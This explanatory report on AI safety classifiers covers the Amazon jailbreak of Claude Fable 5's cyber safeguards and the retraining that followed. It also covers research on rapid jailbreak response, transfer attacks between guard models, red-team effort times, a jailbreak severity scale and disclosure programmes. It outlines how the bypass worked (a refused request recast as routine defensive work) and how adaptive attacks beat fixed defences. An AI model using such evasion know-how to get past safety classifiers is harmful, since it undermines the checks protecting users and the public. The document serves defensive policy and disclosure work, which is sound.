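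How much separate development can achieve depends on why guard models miss the same requests. If they trained on the same flawed examples, developers can reduce the overlap by using different data. If the requests themselves are hard to recognise, independently built classifiers will miss many of them too, and keeping the training examples private won't help.

Karne's requests were fixed in advance, so they don't show how well an evasion developed against one system works on another. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) that attacks developed on one safeguard system succeeded 33% of the time against another they had not been tested on. They advised developers to keep their production filters strictly separate from published models. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a different model from gpt-oss-safeguard but uses the same approach, and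 OpenAI hasn't published how many of their mistakes the two models have in common.

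## The bypass of Claude Fable 5 and the retrained classifier

Anthropic keeps the classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 on its own servers, so attackers can't download them and test prompts in private as they can with Llama Guard. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past them within about two days of the model's release in June 2026. The US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline and retrained a classifier. This is an unusually clear example of how a developer changes a detector after someone reports a single technique.

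### From release to redeployment

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without describing it.

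The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

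Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had announced.

The controls lasted 18 days. Retraining may have taken much less time, since that period includes the government's review and Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready. But 18 days is a little longer than the retraining delay that made sharing much less useful in the invented example of five developers, and Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

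### The dispute over how serious it was

Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist and chief executive of Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but responded to a kind of request that defenders make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

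Moussouris argued that this wasn't a bypass, and that Anthropic couldn't block such requests without making the model worse at fixing software. She gave the Washington Examiner a slightly different account, saying in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". Both accounts can be true if the researchers set out to get past the safeguards but ended up with ordinary defensive work.

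Anthropic accepted that the researchers had found a bypass but called it a borderline case. It repeated the work with weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

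The administration was more worried about who might jailbreak the model next, reasoning that if American researchers could do it within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

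Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check the results. The comparison doesn't resolve the officials' worry, because a second technique might give attackers access to abilities that only Fable 5 has. The time other testers spent looking for such a technique is better evidence about whether one exists.

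The dispute also shows how poorly a warning can be communicated. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had agreed in 2025 to exchange jailbreaks, but none of these accounts mentions that channel. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic, the only company that could retrain the classifier, therefore had to work out which report had prompted the order.

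### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers one known technique that the company had just trained against, so it doesn't measure resistance to new ones.

In Young's test, some open guard models did far worse on new prompts than on familiar ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that Fable 5, before the retraining, blocked nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise, but attacks that adapted to its answers did better. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the 99% figure is based on, or whether anyone tried to adapt Amazon's technique to the new classifier. It says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the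 new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic concedes this but gives no number.

Anthropic could have added a signature more quickly by storing the wording of Amazon's prompts and blocking anything that matched. But anyone could have evaded a narrow pattern by rephrasing the request, and the wording was so ordinary that a broad pattern would have blocked requests from many programmers.

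Retraining takes more steps, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes for a different classifier. The company first rewrites the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules for what content to allow or block, and asks experts to comment. It then produces new training examples from those rules, retrains the classifier on them, and checks that it still catches what it should.

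Retraining changes the weights a classifier uses to judge every request, so it affects more than the technique that prompted it. The classifier may catch rewordings that nobody listed, but it may also start to flag innocent debugging. An operator can delete a signature that causes problems, but fixing a retrained classifier means retraining it again or going back to the old version.

Attackers can still probe the retrained classifier, and because Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked a request, they can see whether each attempt was blocked. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

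### Retraining from a few examples

The idea of responding quickly to jailbreaks, without expecting to stop them all in advance, predates Fable 5. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one successful attack. They used six jailbreaking strategies against three chat models, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its input. For each strategy, they gave the defence a few successful examples. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used these and harmless conversations to update the defence.

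They tested each updated defence on fresh attacks that used the same strategies, and on unseen, altered versions. With a single example of each strategy, retraining Llama Guard 2 cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of the altered ones by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on all 1,000.

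Another defence was close to an automatic signature generator. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed attacks and imitations of them, then refined the patterns to avoid matching harmless prompts. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the retrained classifier once the attacks changed. Learned classifiers usually have this advantage over signatures, and here they had it even though both defences started from the same examples.

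However, the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, much as the BinaryShield team prepared its paraphrases, rather than in response to the new defence. Nobody looked for a new way past the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a developer responds may be able to design attacks that get around the response. They also assume that the developer notices a successful jailbreak soon afterwards, and accept that a fast response isn't enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

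Later results suggest that retraining can cause more false positives than it did in Peng and colleagues' experiments. They set the classifier's threshold so that it refused no more than before, and found only a minimal increase in refusals on harmless chatbot conversations. They suspect the increase was small partly because they had trained the classifier on the same kind of conversations as those in the test. Karne's retrained Qwen3Guard, by contrast, wrongly flagged many more harmless questions than the original did. Anthropic's new classifier also produced more false positives, though how many more is unknown.

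If one example is enough to start from, companies can help one another without pooling thousands of jailbreaks. A single example shared early may give the recipient most of the benefit. Each recipient could also use a different model to generate its own imitations, which might keep the companies' classifiers from becoming too alike. But an attacker who obtained the same example could just as easily have a model imitate it.

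### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A jailbreak makes a request look more innocent than it is. With a wide enough margin, a jailbreak that does this only slightly gets an attacker only answers to requests in the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. To get a dangerous answer, the attacker has to make the request look much more innocent than it is.

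Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as making ransomware
- high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as developing exploits
- low-risk uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
- benign uses, such as debugging

The classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups. They also stop much of the third, which overlaps heavily with the margin, and some of the fourth by mistake. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique reached only the margin. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who fails still gets whatever help that weaker model will give.

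The margin does little against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look entirely innocent. Anthropic acknowledges in its biology update that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

The classifier's wide safety margin also annoys a lot of people. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 rejected innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. The margin was wider still in biology, where the model blocked almost every query at launch. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported that this cut the number of requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. It said the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and those with both good and bad uses, but it published no rate of missed attacks,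 so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower margin.

Margins matter for sharing because companies set them differently. A jailbreak that gets only routine help from Fable 5 might get much more harmful help from a model whose classifier has a narrower margin, so the developer who finds it may underestimate how dangerous it is.

### How long expert testers needed

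Before the release, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break the safeguards. SC Media reports the results from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.

| Testers | Effort | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
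| 10a Labs | 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | An exploit for a Firefox flaw, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Harmful use of tools over several steps, but no complete long attack |

Participants in the public bounty spent an average of about 500 hours for each narrow jailbreak they found. The institute's team found one for single questions in a few hours. An average over many volunteers is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled group can do, and the government was worried about skilled groups. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that its times don't measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

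Earlier figures suggest that safeguards have become harder to break. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the two models compared came out six months apart, and that the gain applies only to certain kinds of harmful request. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

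The difficulty of jailbreaking a model also varies widely between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team, the speaker says that the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to break, while those from others take about five hours. FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs also varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test, but a universal jailbreak that produced help with cyberattacks has since been found for it.

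Expert hours may also become a less reliable measure of attackers' effort as software automates the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had no chance to test Fable 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, before release. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the public version, Fable 5.1, but this is the developer's own judgement.

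All these figures measure the time to a first success. A more useful measure for deciding about sharing would be how long the same testers take to find a new technique after the developer blocks their first one, both when the fix stays private and when other companies are told about it. Amazon's researchers would have been well placed to test this on the retrained classifier.

### Grading a jailbreak

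The June dispute might have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from 0, for informative findings, to 4, for critical ones, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

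An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

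Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would presumably score zero too, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic drafted it within weeks of arguing the same point to the government.

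A jailbreak gets the full score on the discoverability axis if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The same jailbreak can therefore become more severe without any change to the model if someone posts it online or leaks it.

Scoring jailbreaks for discoverability could help companies decide what to share. A jailbreak that anyone can find is fairly safe to circulate, since attackers gain little from a leak and other developers need it urgently. One that took months to find is riskier to circulate, and other developers need it less urgently. But attackers may already know a confidential technique, since they and vendors often find the same flaws independently. A low discoverability score might then lead a developer to postpone a fix because it wrongly assumes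 the technique is still secret.

### Who may tell whom

A grade helps only if the finding reaches the companies it affects, and there may be several because jailbreaks often transfer between similar models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how hard it is for an outside researcher to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

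Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google has argued that a reporting programme is the wrong answer because jailbreaks need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The 2024 experiments support this claim for known strategies, but not for attackers who adapt to the fix.

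Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and may publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, and Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legal channel may be tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

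Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year, grade them against one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would then give developers limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's existing process.

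| Arrangement | What it passes on | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Jailbreaks | The company running the bounty | On submission, with publication only if the company consents |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anthropic, and any other affected developer the researcher chooses | On submission, with publication at an agreed time |
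| Anthropic's commitments to the US government | Significant jailbreaks, patterns of misuse and new safeguards for testing | Government agencies | After a quick investigation |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | A grade, which need not reveal the technique | Other developers and governments | After assessment |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Jailbreaks, grades and shared data for training classifiers | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | At the same time, under an embargo, with publication afterwards |

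Notifying all the developers at once, rather than telling one company first, lets them start retraining on the same day. But it also gives more people a working jailbreak before anyone has blocked it, and a leak at that stage would do the most harm, as with Microsoft's early warnings. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by sending a jailbreak only to developers whose models it had found to be vulnerable. Hosting the shared training data securely, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, might also help if developers could use the data without each keeping a copy.

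An embargo has to be long enough for the slowest developer to retrain. Software embargoes have traditionally lasted a few months, much longer than the 18 days or less that Anthropic needed. A shorter embargo would put more pressure on slow companies and give attackers less time to find the same technique independently. But a company that rushes may skip the checks for false positives, and its users would then have more legitimate requests blocked.

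Both authors have an interest in better terms for people who find jailbreaks, since Barton-Cooper reports them and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Still, the clearinghouse they propose would publish information that nobody outside the companies has now: how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were, and how long each developer took to fix them.
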